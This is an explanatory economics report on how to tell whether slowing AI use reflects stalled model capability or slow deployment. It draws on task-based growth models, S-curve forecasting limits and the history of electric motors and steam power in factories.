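# Telling a plateau in AI capability from a lag in AI deployment

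## The competing explanations for a slowdown

Forecasters of AI's economic effects rely mostly on indirect measures, such as how many people use AI systems, how much firms spend on them, and how much workers produce per hour. When one of these measures flattens or grows more slowly than expected, forecasters have to decide why, because the possible causes imply very different futures. The models may have stopped improving, in which case most of their economic effects have already arrived. Or the models may already be able to do far more than they are used for, with firms years behind in adopting them, in which case most of the effects are still to come. The slowdown could also reflect bottlenecks elsewhere in production, or statistics that miss part of what AI contributes.

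### From a better model to measured output

A better model shows up in economic data only after someone builds a product around it, people adopt the product and use it for a substantial share of their work, and statisticians measure the results. *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, divides this path into stages. Invention is the development of new methods that raise what AI can do, such as large language models. Innovation is turning those methods into products. Adoption is the decision to use a product, and diffusion is the broader social process through which the technology spreads. A review in the legal journal Jotwell gives an example from law, in which a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that runs on it is an innovation, and diffusion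 happens when law firms widely adopt the tool.

Researchers use a different measure for each stage. In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides for a World Bank talk, Narayanan matched stages to measures roughly as follows, splitting diffusion into an early and a late part.

| Stage | Usual evidence | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Invention: new methods and capabilities | Benchmarks, which are standard tests of models | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
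| Innovation: products and applications | Uplift studies, which compare people's work with and without a tool | Products work often but not reliably |
| Early adoption: first users | Surveys | Users need time to learn; safety worries |
| Adaptation: organisations change around the technology | Economic statistics | Reorganisation, laws and norms |

Progress at one stage is weak evidence of progress at the next. A model can pass the bar exam, but, as Narayanan points out, lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions. People may also have access to a capability without using it. Hundreds of millions of people had access to ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. But almost a year after ChatGPT first offered them, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day, Narayanan and Kapoor reported in a follow-up guide in their newsletter,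 AI as Normal Technology.

Adoption, meaning whether a person or firm uses AI at all, also differs from intensity of use, meaning how much of their work they use it for. According to Narayanan's slides, about 40% of US adults use generative AI, but only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours involve it. The slides use this share of hours to estimate a labour productivity gain of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Each end of that range is a quarter of the corresponding share of hours, so the calculation in effect assumes that an hour of work with AI produces about 25% more than an hour without it. The number of users in a survey could therefore level off while hours per user, and the resulting productivity gains, continue to rise.

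The last step is measured output, where two statistics matter. Labour productivity is total output divided by hours worked. Total factor productivity is the part of output growth that remains after accounting for changes in measured labour and capital. The difference is important for AI because firms are buying a lot of equipment. More machines per worker can raise labour productivity even if nobody has found a better way of working, while total factor productivity rises only when the same inputs yield more.

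Brookings (2026), in a briefing for a policy dialogue, warned that discussions conflate model capability with "micro" productivity (what happens to particular workers on particular tasks) and "macro" productivity (what happens to a sector or a whole economy). AI researchers' forecasts also distinguish between what machines can do and what they are used to do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a large survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. Their median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires the economy to put such machines to work, was 2116. The 69-year gap is not a measurement of the delay, since rewording a question can move such answers by ten to fifteen years.

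### Plateau, shortfall and lag

Capability here means what a model can do at acceptable quality and cost when someone has set it up properly for the task. A capability plateau is a marked slowdown or halt in the improvement of the best models. A capability shortfall means that models are still below what a job requires, whether or not they are improving. A deployment lag is the delay between a capability existing and people using it widely and well.

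A shortfall in capability is easy to mistake for a plateau, because usage can stay flat in both cases. Suppose a law firm will let a tool draft contracts once fewer than one draft in a hundred contains a serious error. The first model makes such an error in one draft in ten, and each year's new model halves the rate. After three years the rate is one in eighty, which is still too high for the firm. In the fourth year it drops to one in 160 and the firm can start using the tool. Someone who watched only the firm's usage would have seen zero for three years and might have concluded that capability had stalled, when the models had become eight times more reliable but were not yet reliable enough for the firm.

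A plateau in capability is easy to confuse with a lag in deployment because models are uneven. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) described capabilities as "jagged" because leading systems in early 2026 could answer expert-level science questions yet struggled to recover from basic errors in longer workflows. A job that includes one of these weak spots may stay out of reach for several generations of models, even as they improve at other tasks. The report also treats a plateau as possible, listing slower progress through 2030, perhaps from a shortage of data or energy, as plausible alongside continued and faster progress.

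Narayanan and Kapoor's guide treats reaching a capability threshold as necessary for an impact but not always sufficient. They stress that AI as Normal Technology predicts gradual effects even if models keep advancing rapidly. They were therefore surprised in 2025 when readers warmed to their view out of disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5. Those readers saw GPT-5 as a sign of a plateau and took that as support for a theory of lag.

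### Four explanations from 2017

Economists faced a version of this puzzle several years before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2019), a chapter first presented in 2017, describes an apparent conflict between rapid progress in AI and slow productivity growth. Error rates on ImageNet, a test of image recognition, fell from over 30% in 2010 to under 5% in 2016. But US labour productivity grew by only 1.3% a year from 2005 to 2016, less than half the 2.8% of the decade before, and growth slowed in nearly every other rich country too. Robert Solow had made a similar complaint about computers in 1987. The chapter offers four possible explanations for the conflict.

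The simplest explanation is false hopes, meaning that the technology will not amount to much. Earlier hopes for technology have proved false. Nuclear power never became too cheap to meter, and in 1967 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be substantially solved within a generation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argued against this explanation that a few applications could add up to a noticeable gain. For example, if autonomous vehicles allowed 1.5 million drivers to do the work of 3.5 million, US labour productivity would rise by 1.7%, or 0.17% a year if the change took a decade. This calculation assumes that the vehicles arrive, which someone who suspects false hopes will dispute.

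They also disputed that a decade of weak productivity growth predicts weak growth afterwards. In US data since 1948, labour productivity growth in one ten-year period explained less than 1% of the variation in growth over the next (R² = 0.009). The regression has fifty observations from under seventy years, so the ten-year windows overlap heavily and contain only a handful of independent decades. The result still undermines a forecast that simply extends the recent trend, but it doesn't support a forecast of a boom.

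In this report, "false hopes" covers three possibilities. Models might stop improving, which is a plateau. They might keep improving but remain below what most jobs need, which is a shortfall. Or they might do their tasks well, but the tasks might turn out not to matter much.

If mismeasurement is the explanation, the gains have already arrived but the statistics don't capture them. Smartphones and social networks take up hours of people's time and cost little, so they barely register in gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what an economy produces. But statisticians also missed gains in earlier eras, so mismeasurement can explain a slowdown only if the unmeasured part has grown. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite four studies, each with its own methods and data, which found that mismeasurement was not the main cause.

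Another possible explanation is that a few firms capture the gains from AI while others waste effort trying to take them away. Two of the most profitable early uses of AI were targeting online advertisements and automated trading, where one firm's gain is largely another's loss. The productivity gap between the top firms and average ones had also widened. But gains can be unequal without being wasted, and the waste would have to be very large to cancel out the total gains. AI as Normal Technology has since argued that competition in law and scientific research can turn productivity gains into an arms race in which everyone produces more but society benefits little.

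"Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox" favours the fourth of its explanations, implementation and restructuring lags. A general-purpose technology is one that spreads across most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. It takes time to pay off because firms must build up enough of it to affect national totals, and must also invest in the training, software, data and reorganisation it needs before it is worth much. Investors look ahead to the payoff while statisticians record the past, so enthusiasm can coexist with poor figures. The lag explanation is appealing largely because, unlike false hopes or mismeasurement, it doesn't require anyone to be wrong. It also calls for caution, because it can remain consistent with a long run of disappointing data.

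### Weak links and falling prices

Two more explanations have become prominent since then. One is the weak link, a step in production that AI does not speed up and that therefore limits the whole process. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that a desktop computer now gives its owner 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. The computer inverts a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

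In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the slides of a talk based partly on that essay, Jones (2026) says that software makes up about 2% of US GDP and that, because of weak links, an infinite supply of it would make the country only about 2% richer. If production were a sequence of steps in which software took up 2% of the time, making that step instantaneous would leave the other 98%, so output per hour would rise by a factor of 1/0.98, or about 2%. This assumes that nobody can use abundant software to replace the other steps, and the gain is larger where they can.

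Even if every firm had adopted an excellent AI tool, a laboratory test or a regulator's approval could still hold back output. AI as Normal Technology suggests this will happen often, because earlier waves of technology have already sped up much of what computers can easily speed up, so the parts of a workflow that AI tackles tend not to be the bottlenecks. Weak links need not keep gains small forever. In Jones's account, growth can accelerate greatly once machines take over most of the remaining steps, so the gains arrive late and early data understate them.

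Falling prices create a different problem, which affects spending and output figures more than counts of users. If the price of a task halves and people buy twice as many, spending stays the same. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that US spending on AI computing grew by about 144% a year in 2024 and 2025. Developers sell AI output by the token, a fragment of a word, and the lowest price per token at a fixed level of performance was falling 35-fold a year. Answers were also getting about 2.2 times longer each year, which reduces the real saving to about 16-fold. Multiplying that by the 2.4-fold growth in spending gives roughly 39-fold annual growth in the output that users received. Total AI output, which includes the slower-growing work of training models, grew by more than 2,000% a year.

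These figures depend heavily on the choice of price index. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that the quality-adjusted price per token fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, compared with 97% a year for a 35-fold fall. The two studies cover different periods, and Korinek and McKelvey followed the cheapest model in each performance tier, while Zhu estimated how list prices vary with capability across the whole market. Zhu also found no fall from January to July 2026, and could not establish a fall in the price of a completed task. Standard methods can still miss most of a decline when one occurs. On Zhu's main estimate, indices that follow each existing model's price missed 86% of the decline, because the improvement came through new models that sold at similar prices to the ones they surpassed.

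A 2,000% rise in benchmark-adjusted output also does not mean that AI is worth 2,000% more to its users. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) argues that extra speed and power may bring diminishing value beyond some level. Korinek and McKelvey themselves do not claim that the mismeasurement of AI is large enough yet to change headline GDP materially. Falling prices are therefore a good reason to distrust a flat spending series, but so far they do not adequately explain weak economy-wide productivity.

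### What each reading implies for a forecast

Call centres show how much the expected productivity gain depends on which explanation is right. About 2.2 million people worked in the larger US centres in 2015. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated that if AI let the centres do the same work with 60% fewer people, US labour productivity would rise by about 1%. If, hypothetically, AI had replaced 15% of those workers and that share had stopped rising, the 330,000 jobs replaced would amount to a gain of about 0.3%, based on the 122 million private-sector workers in 2016.

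If the models cannot handle the remaining calls and have stopped improving, 0.3% is the ceiling. If the models could already replace the full 60%, but the centres have yet to connect them to customer records and reorganise their staff, a further 0.8% or so is still to come, at a pace that depends on managers. If the models fall short but are still improving, the same 0.8% could follow, but the timing would depend on developers, and training call-centre managers would do little to speed it up. And if each refund needs a supervisor's signature, neither better models nor more willing managers will help much until somebody changes that rule.

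A plateau and a lag can also occur at the same time. If developers stopped improving their models tomorrow, and those models could already do the work of 60% of the staff, the centres would still have that 0.8% to gain. A plateau implies little further gain only if the models stop improving near the level of capability that firms already use.

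## Why a slowdown in use does not reveal its own cause

How much people use AI depends both on what the models can do and on how far people have deployed them. A usage figure combines the two, so it can't show either one separately.

### Use as capability times deployment

Let C be the share of work tasks that AI can do at acceptable quality and cost, and let A be the share of those tasks where someone has deployed it. Observed use, U, is the share of all work tasks that people do with AI, so

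U = C × A

If AI can do 16% of tasks (C) and firms have deployed it for a quarter of those (A), then it is used for 4% of all tasks (U). For small changes, the growth rate of U is roughly the growth rate of C plus the growth rate of A. Growth in use can therefore slow because C, A, or both are growing more slowly.

The table follows two imaginary economies over four years. One has a capability plateau and the other a deployment lag.

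| Year | Use (U) in both | Plateau: C | Plateau: A | Lag: C | Lag: A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 16% | 25% | 16% | 25% |
| 2 | 8% | 20% | 40% | 32% | 25% |
| 3 | 12% | 20% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| 4 | 14% | 20% | 70% | 80% | 17.5% |

Use follows the same path in both economies, with annual growth slowing from 100% to 50% and then to 17%. In the plateau economy, the models stop improving after the second year, and use then grows only because firms are catching up with what the models can already do. In the lag economy, the models can do five times as many tasks in the fourth year as in the first. A falls there even though firms deploy AI for more tasks every year, because new tasks become feasible faster than firms deploy AI for them.

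If capability froze after the fourth year, use could rise from 14% to at most 20% in the plateau economy and at most 80% in the lag economy.

More years of usage data wouldn't identify the cause of the slowdown. For any usage series U, any path for C that stays at or above U fits the data perfectly if A is set to U divided by C. Use of 14% shows only that AI can do at least 14% of tasks. Even that assumes people use AI only where it does acceptable work, and some people surely use it for tasks it does badly.

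Economists have built models of the same form. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) studies how rapid AI adoption might cause an economic contraction. Its model multiplies the share of tasks that AI could technically automate by the share of those that firms actually automate. Each share has its own ceiling. If the ceilings are 60% for the first and 80% for the second, automation stops at 48% of all tasks. Swapping the two ceilings gives the same result.

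Chen also assumes that the deployed share, A, never falls. This is reasonable for a fixed list of tasks, but it rules out the lag economy, where the list keeps getting longer. Suppose a forecaster knew that A was 25% in the first year and made the same assumption. From use of 14% in the fourth year, the forecaster would conclude that AI could do at most 56% of tasks, when the true figure is 80%.

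### What an S-curve can and cannot show

Perhaps the shape of the usage curve could reveal its ceiling. New technologies often spread along an S-curve, in which use accelerates, passes an inflection point where it is rising fastest, and then levels off. The most common version is the logistic curve, which solves

dy/dt = k (1 − y/L) y

where y is current use, k is the growth rate at the start and L is the ceiling. The term in brackets slows growth as use approaches the ceiling. While use is still far below the ceiling, the term is close to 1 whatever the ceiling is, so early data contain very little information about L.

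Two logistic curves can both start at 1% with a growth rate (k) of 0.5 a year but have different ceilings, one at 20% and the other at 80%.

| Year | Ceiling of 20% | Ceiling of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 5.6% | 6.8% |
| 8 | 14.8% | 32.7% |

After two years the gap between the two curves is about 0.2 percentage points, while a survey of 5,000 people would have a margin of error of about 0.4 points. A slightly higher growth rate would also hide the gap, since raising k from 0.5 to 0.535 on the lower curve makes the two meet at year two. By year eight the curves are far apart, but the lower one passed its inflection point shortly before year six, so its levelling off is already visible without fitting a curve.

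Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, examined why forecasts from S-curves go wrong so often. They simulated an epidemic and fitted a logistic curve to the cases at successive dates. Before the real inflection point, the fitted curve kept placing it close to the date of the fit. A logistic curve reaches its inflection point at half its ceiling, so such a fit also tends to put the ceiling at about twice the current level, however high the real one is. They recommend treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that growth meets strong resistance early on.

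Better data would not always help. Sandberg and colleagues describe a family of S-curves that grow exponentially until they reach half their ceiling and then slow. For these curves, even unlimited, perfectly accurate data from below 10% could not distinguish a ceiling of 20% from one of 80%. The first adopters may also differ from everyone else. In one pair of simulated epidemics, a tenth of the population differed from the rest in immunity and incubation time. The two epidemics had very different settings, yet their case counts matched for 18 days before diverging sharply. Similarly, data on how programmers adopted AI may be of little use in predicting how hospitals will.

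Knowing something about the underlying process makes it easier to estimate a ceiling. In 500 trials, Sandberg and colleagues estimated a ceiling whose true value was 1 from five noisy points before the inflection. The average estimate was 0.88 when they also had to estimate the growth rate, and 1.04 when they knew it. But they began by assuming that the ceiling was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, which made the task easier because the true value was in the middle of that range. Nobody forecasting AI use has such a range to start from.

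*Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) reports the same difficulty with artificial logistic data, where observations from the early and middle parts of the curve left an extremely wide range of plausible ceilings. By contrast, *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (2024) fits a logistic curve to the cumulative output of US oil from traditional extraction, using data that covered 85% of the curve, and puts the uncertainty about its ceiling at only ±2.8%. Even this ceiling applies only to traditional extraction, and a new method starts a new curve.

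Forecasters fit such curves to AI. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* used payment records from Ramp, a corporate card company, which showed nearly 40% of US businesses paying for AI. It projected about 80% by 2028 from what it called a naive fit. The share of businesses has a known ceiling of 100%, but the ceiling on the share of tasks is C, which can move while the forecaster is fitting the curve.

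### When output stalls anyway

Weak links, the tasks that AI doesn't speed up, can stall output even when the models are improving and everyone is using them. Suppose a job takes ten hours and AI speeds up half of it tenfold. The job now takes 5.5 hours, so the worker produces 1.82 times as much. If AI speeds up the same half a hundredfold, output rises to 1.98 times the original. Speeding up that half can never more than double output. Going from tenfold to hundredfold adds only 9% to output, so someone who looks only at output might conclude that AI capability has plateaued.

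*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) builds a model of economic growth around such weak links. Production consists of many tasks, and either people or machines can do each one. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. Even with unlimited amounts of all tasks but one, output could not exceed the amount of the remaining task.

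Jones and Tonetti first ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some set of tasks. If those tasks account for a share s of GDP, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

The paper's main value for σ is 0.3. At that value, if AI did half of all paid work with infinite productivity, output would rise by less than a fifth. Half of all paid work is about a third of GDP.

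This result is very sensitive to σ. Output rises to 1.5 times its original level when σ is 0.5, and to 2.6 times when σ is 0.7. Jones and Tonetti cite studies that estimate the elasticity between capital and labour at roughly 0.3 to 0.7. They treat those estimates as upper bounds on σ, because firms can also respond to prices by automating more tasks, which makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than the tasks are.

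The calculation also assumes that everyone else stays in their current work. In the ten-hour job, output nearly doubled because the worker spent the time saved on the rest of the work. If all the people and equipment freed by AI could move to the remaining two-thirds of the economy and be equally productive there, output would rise by at least half, even if nobody could substitute one task for another. Retraining an accountant as an electrician takes years, so the calculation's smaller figure may be a better guide to the short run than to the long run.

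Their model also implies that adoption could surge without any immediate rise in productivity. A firm switches a task from a worker to a machine when the machine becomes cheaper. If costs change smoothly, the two cost the same at the moment of the switch, so switching adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes later, because machines improve faster than people do. This delay would occur even without the reorganisation costs behind the productivity J-curve, in which output looks weak while firms invest in changing how they work.

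Jones and Tonetti estimate that if no further tasks had been automated after 1950, US private business would have lost at least 87% of its growth in total factor productivity up to 2023. No official data series records which tasks machines do, so they had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list essential tasks and estimate how far each had been automated over the decades. The results depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. Jones and Tonetti's main estimate is that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performed. If automation proceeded at half the rate ChatGPT reported, that figure falls to 0.1.

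The projections of future growth add a feedback loop in which higher output pays for more research, research improves machines, and better machines make it worthwhile to automate more tasks. If machines keep improving at their historical pace, annual growth rises from about 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than with constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

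Jones and Tonetti also varied how far automation can eventually go. In their model, growth explodes if machines take over every task, but eventually falls towards 0.5% a year if 3% of tasks always need a person. Yet at the historical pace of improvement, the two paths are indistinguishable for 75 years. GDP, like the early part of an S-curve, therefore contains almost no information about the ceiling until the economy gets close to it.

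Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement about AI and growth to how seriously each side takes these bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor (2026), replying to Jones and Tonetti in *weak links and limits to economic growth*, predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, arguing that automation will come earlier than they allow. Weak output today is only slight evidence against that prediction.

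Income data can mislead in a similar way, because AI's share of income could shrink even as its use spreads rapidly. Jones and Tonetti report that computers' share of US private business income fell from about 4.3% in the late 1990s to about 3% now, even though computing power has grown enormously. When the elasticity of substitution between two inputs (σ) is below 1, a fall in one input's price reduces its share of income. If σ were 0.3 for AI and labour, halving the price of AI relative to wages would cut AI's income relative to labour's by 38%.

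Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, tried to avoid some of these problems by separating the industry that produces AI from the firms that use it. A falling quality-adjusted price for AI services indicates that producers are making progress, while AI's share of income gives indirect evidence of how users substitute between inputs. Their trial price index suggested that AI would spread widely in the coming years. Their preliminary estimates of substitution were less encouraging, and were consistent both with too little investment in reorganisation and with weak links. The first of these is a deployment lag, so even this more careful approach did not rule out two of the competing explanations.

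### Five tests

Some proposed indicators are too ambiguous to separate the causes. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) suggests watching whether adoption levels off in sectors with heavy regulation, licensing and liability, and argues that if it does, institutional friction is the dominant constraint. But health care is the article's main example of both friction and work that may be too hard for AI. Hospitals might stop adopting AI because of the rules, or because the models can't do enough of what nurses do.

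A useful test either measures C directly or changes C or A while holding the other fixed. The table lists five such tests and the result to expect under each cause. The plateau column applies when deployment has nearly caught up with the models, and the weak-link column applies when the AI does its own step well.

| Test | Capability plateau | Capability shortfall | Deployment lag | Weak link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
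| Measure capability directly | Scores stop rising on tests that still have hard questions | Scores rise but remain below what jobs require | Models can do far more than firms use them for | Scores are high or rising |
| Test models on work with adoption frictions removed | Models fail, and new ones do no better | Models fail, but new ones come closer | Models succeed | The AI's step succeeds, but the whole job speeds up little |
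| Ask non-users why they abstain | Recent results were not good enough, and the complaints persist | Recent results were not good enough, but the complaints change with new models | They lack time, training, data or permission | The delays are in steps AI doesn't touch |
| See whether use of an unchanged model keeps growing | Use levels off | Use levels off until a better model arrives | Use keeps growing as firms adapt | Use may grow, but output barely does |
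| See whether use jumps when a better model is released | Releases are barely better, so total use hardly moves | Total use jumps as new tasks become feasible | People switch models, but total use changes little | Use may jump, but output barely moves |

The most obvious approach is to measure capability directly, and the measurement need not be very precise. In the fourth year of the worked example, an estimate of C that was wrong by 20 percentage points would still be good enough to tell 20% from 80%. But the measurement has to cover the tasks that make up people's jobs, and most benchmarks are much narrower. It also has to be repeated, because a single score is not enough to tell a plateau from a shortfall.

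To measure capability without adoption frictions, researchers can give a model the files, software and instructions that a well-organised employer would provide, and have experienced people judge the finished work. At the law firm in the earlier example, such a test would have shown the models improving while the firm's usage stayed at zero. Deciding what counts as a friction is difficult, however. If researchers spend a day gathering documents and working out what the client wants, they may have removed an obstacle to deployment or done the hardest part of the lawyer's job themselves.

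Non-users can report obstacles that testing a model would not reveal, such as a manager's ban or records that exist only on paper. But their views of AI can also be out of date. A person who tried a free chatbot two years ago and found it unreliable will describe a capability shortfall that may no longer exist. Surveys should therefore ask what people tried and when. "It isn't useful for my work" is particularly hard to interpret, because it could come from someone who tested AI thoroughly or someone who never tried it.

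If the model, its price and the tools around it all stay the same, so does C, and any growth in use must come from A. Continued growth then shows that firms hadn't finished deploying what was already available, but not that newer models are improving, since use in the plateau economy rose from 8% to 14% after capability had stopped improving. Flat use is weaker evidence than growing use, because a firm that needs two years to reorganise may not increase its use in that time.

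Developers rarely leave a model unchanged long enough to run this test cleanly. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* attributes the rising activity of existing users to improved models and to the discovery of new uses, which mixes C with A. *State of AI* (2026) studies OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many companies' models. It follows groups of users who started with a particular model in the same month. About 40% of users in the earliest groups for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet were still active on those models in the fifth month, a considerably higher share than in later groups. The study interprets such loyalty as a sign that the model had made some task feasible for the first time. It acknowledges that switching costs could also produce this loyalty, in which case it would reveal little about capability.

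A new release changes C abruptly, while training, management and regulation stay much the same for a few weeks. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) examines three releases using OpenRouter data from January to April 2025. Use of each new model jumped and then stabilised within weeks. Use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which means that much of the newer model's jump came from existing users switching. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash grew quickly without an obvious fall in use of comparable models, which suggests that it created new demand.

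Use of a new model can grow because existing users switch to it, without any new demand for AI. Epoch AI found that nearly all paid use of Anthropic's models on OpenRouter moved to the latest version within two months. Developers can often change models with little effort, so this shift does not prove that the new version made more work feasible or that firms deploy AI quickly in general.

Even new demand is difficult to attribute. Gemini 2.0 Flash was cheap but not especially capable on benchmarks, so its price may have attracted users. A lower price increases C as defined here, because it makes more tasks feasible at acceptable cost, but it doesn't mean that models are getting smarter. Fradkin also warns that a release might bring people to OpenRouter who were already using AI elsewhere. And in a fast-growing market, use rises after almost any event. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to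 the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) estimates that weekly use of the leading US labs' closed models on OpenRouter rose from 0.34 trillion to 13.2 trillion tokens after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a rival with freely downloadable weights. R1 is very unlikely to have caused all of that rise.

A better design compares groups that a release should affect differently, and analyses price cuts separately. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (2026) does this by sorting OpenAI's announcements into price cuts, new models and combinations of the two. The effects on reviews differed considerably between these categories, and those of new models were robust. A similar study of total AI use could compare occupations where only the new model passes a friction-free test with occupations where the old model already passed. Use should jump mainly in the first group if capability was the constraint,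 but rise slowly in both groups, at a pace largely unrelated to the release date, if deployment was.

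## What the history of steam, electricity and computers shows

Economists who see AI's weak effect on productivity as a deployment lag base much of their case on history. Steam engines, electric motors and computers all spread for decades before they did much for national productivity, and anyone who had written them off in the meantime would have been wrong. Users were usually both slow to exploit these machines and sensibly waiting for better ones. Historians can check this because they know roughly how good and how cheap the machines were at each date.

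### Electric motors and the factory

The standard example is electricity, largely because the economic historian Paul David compared the computer with the dynamo, or electric generator, in a 1990 essay. Thomas Edison introduced central power stations in the early 1880s, but productivity in US manufacturing did not surge until the 1920s. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) restates the argument and traces how slowly factories switched to electric motors. These motors made up well under half a percent of the mechanical horsepower in US factories at the end of the 1880s, about 5% in 1899 and 11% in 1904, and passed 50% only around 1920.

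*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how a steam-powered factory was built around its engine. One steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts, usually three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried power from the shafts to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The whole network turned all day, even when few machines were in use. If a shaft broke, work stopped in the whole room.

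The first electrified factories kept nearly all of the setup built for steam power. Their owners replaced the steam engine with a large motor connected to the same shafts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, the motors sat in the basement near the engines they had replaced, and one of them drove 1,200 looms. Electricity let the mill draw power from a dam upriver, but nothing changed on the weaving floor.

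Manufacturers then tried "group drive", in which several smaller motors each turned a short shaft for a cluster of machines. They could remove the shafts altogether only with "unit drive", in which every machine had its own motor. According to David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999), this mattered much more than the savings on fuel. Without heavy overhead shafts, a factory could be a light, single-storey building. Managers could arrange machines in the order in which materials passed through them, and rearrange one department without shutting down the rest. Workers could also set the pace, as the steam engine had before, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*.

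The gains were large when they came. David and Wright report that total factor productivity in US manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups, so a few isolated inventions can't explain it. In Devine's figures, output per hour of work rose by 72% over that decade, and output per unit of capital rose by 52% after falling by half over the previous forty years.

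David and Wright argue that factory owners waited so long mainly because their old plants still worked. Tearing down a serviceable factory to get a better layout rarely paid, so unit drive had to wait until firms built new plants, which they did in large numbers in the 1920s. Around the same time, power from large regional utilities became much cheaper, and the end of mass immigration from Europe pushed up wages. After 1920, industrial workers' hourly wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to other prices, than a decade earlier, which gave employers a strong reason to use labour better. Redesigned factories therefore explain only part of the surge.

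David adds a mathematical reason to expect late gains. Suppose a new method saves a fraction s of production costs, and a share f of production uses it. Average cost is then 1 − sf times its old level, and productivity grows at the rate

s f′ / (1 − s f)

where f′ is the speed at which f is rising. If f follows a logistic curve, f′ is greatest when f is 50%. The denominator goes on shrinking after that, so productivity growth peaks slightly later, at about 54% if the method saves 30% of costs. By this logic, a technology involved in at most a few percent of work hours, as generative AI is in Narayanan's slides, should have little effect on productivity yet. That would be true whether or not the models had stopped improving.

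Electrical technology was also still improving while factory owners were choosing between it and steam. Before 1885 electric motors usually had less than one horsepower. Frank Sprague then introduced reliable motors of up to 15 horsepower, but in 1891 steam was still cheaper for plants that needed a lot of power. David dates the main components of a universal electricity supply to about 1902. The real price of power fell by 1.3% a year in the decade before that, by 6.8% a year in the next decade, and by 10% a year from 1912 to 1920. Between 1902 and 1920 the real price fell by more than three-quarters.

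Since capability includes acceptable cost, the first twenty years of the delay look mostly like a capability shortfall. The next twenty look more like a deployment lag, although falling prices were helping to end it. The clearest case of pure lag is the handful of older plants that, according to Devine, still turned their line shafts with electric motors in the 1960s.

### Steam: mostly a wait for better engines

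Steam took even longer to raise productivity. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, and Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimates that steam took about 80 years to have a major effect on British productivity. Crafts used growth accounting, which divides growth in output per worker among its sources. Steam contributed to this growth because each worker had more steam power to work with and because better technology made that power cheaper.

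For example, the annual cost of one horsepower from a stationary engine fell from £7.90 in 1870 to £4.00 in 1910, in 1900 prices. Britain had about 9.66 million steam horsepower in 1910, so the saving was worth £37.7 million a year, or 1.84% of GDP. Over forty years, that comes to about 0.05 percentage points of growth a year. The increase in horsepower per worker added another 0.09 percentage points. Crafts made similar estimates for railways and steamships and added them up.

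| Period | Steam's contribution to British labour productivity growth (percentage points a year) | State of the technology |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | Watt's low-pressure engine |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | Little improvement in mill engines |
| 1830–50 | 0.20 | First railways |
| 1850–70 | 0.41 | High-pressure engines; a national rail network |
| 1870–1910 | 0.31 | Steamships on long routes |

Slow adoption by mill owners explains little of this. In 1830 steam had only just caught up with water as a source of power in Britain, and a water wheel was still cheaper for many businesses. Watt's engine burned about 12.5 pounds of coal per horsepower per hour. High-pressure engines cut that to 5 pounds by mid-century, and later ones to 2. The problem was worse for early steamships, which needed so much coal that they had little room for cargo. As late as 1870, steamships were profitable only on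 voyages of up to about 3,500 miles.

Steam even had something like a capability plateau. In a Manchester textile mill, a year's supply of one horsepower cost £20.40 in both 1800 and 1830. Over those thirty years, the steam power installed across Britain nearly quintupled, from 35,000 to 165,000 horsepower. Use of a technology can therefore grow while the technology itself stagnates, as in the plateau economy of the worked example.

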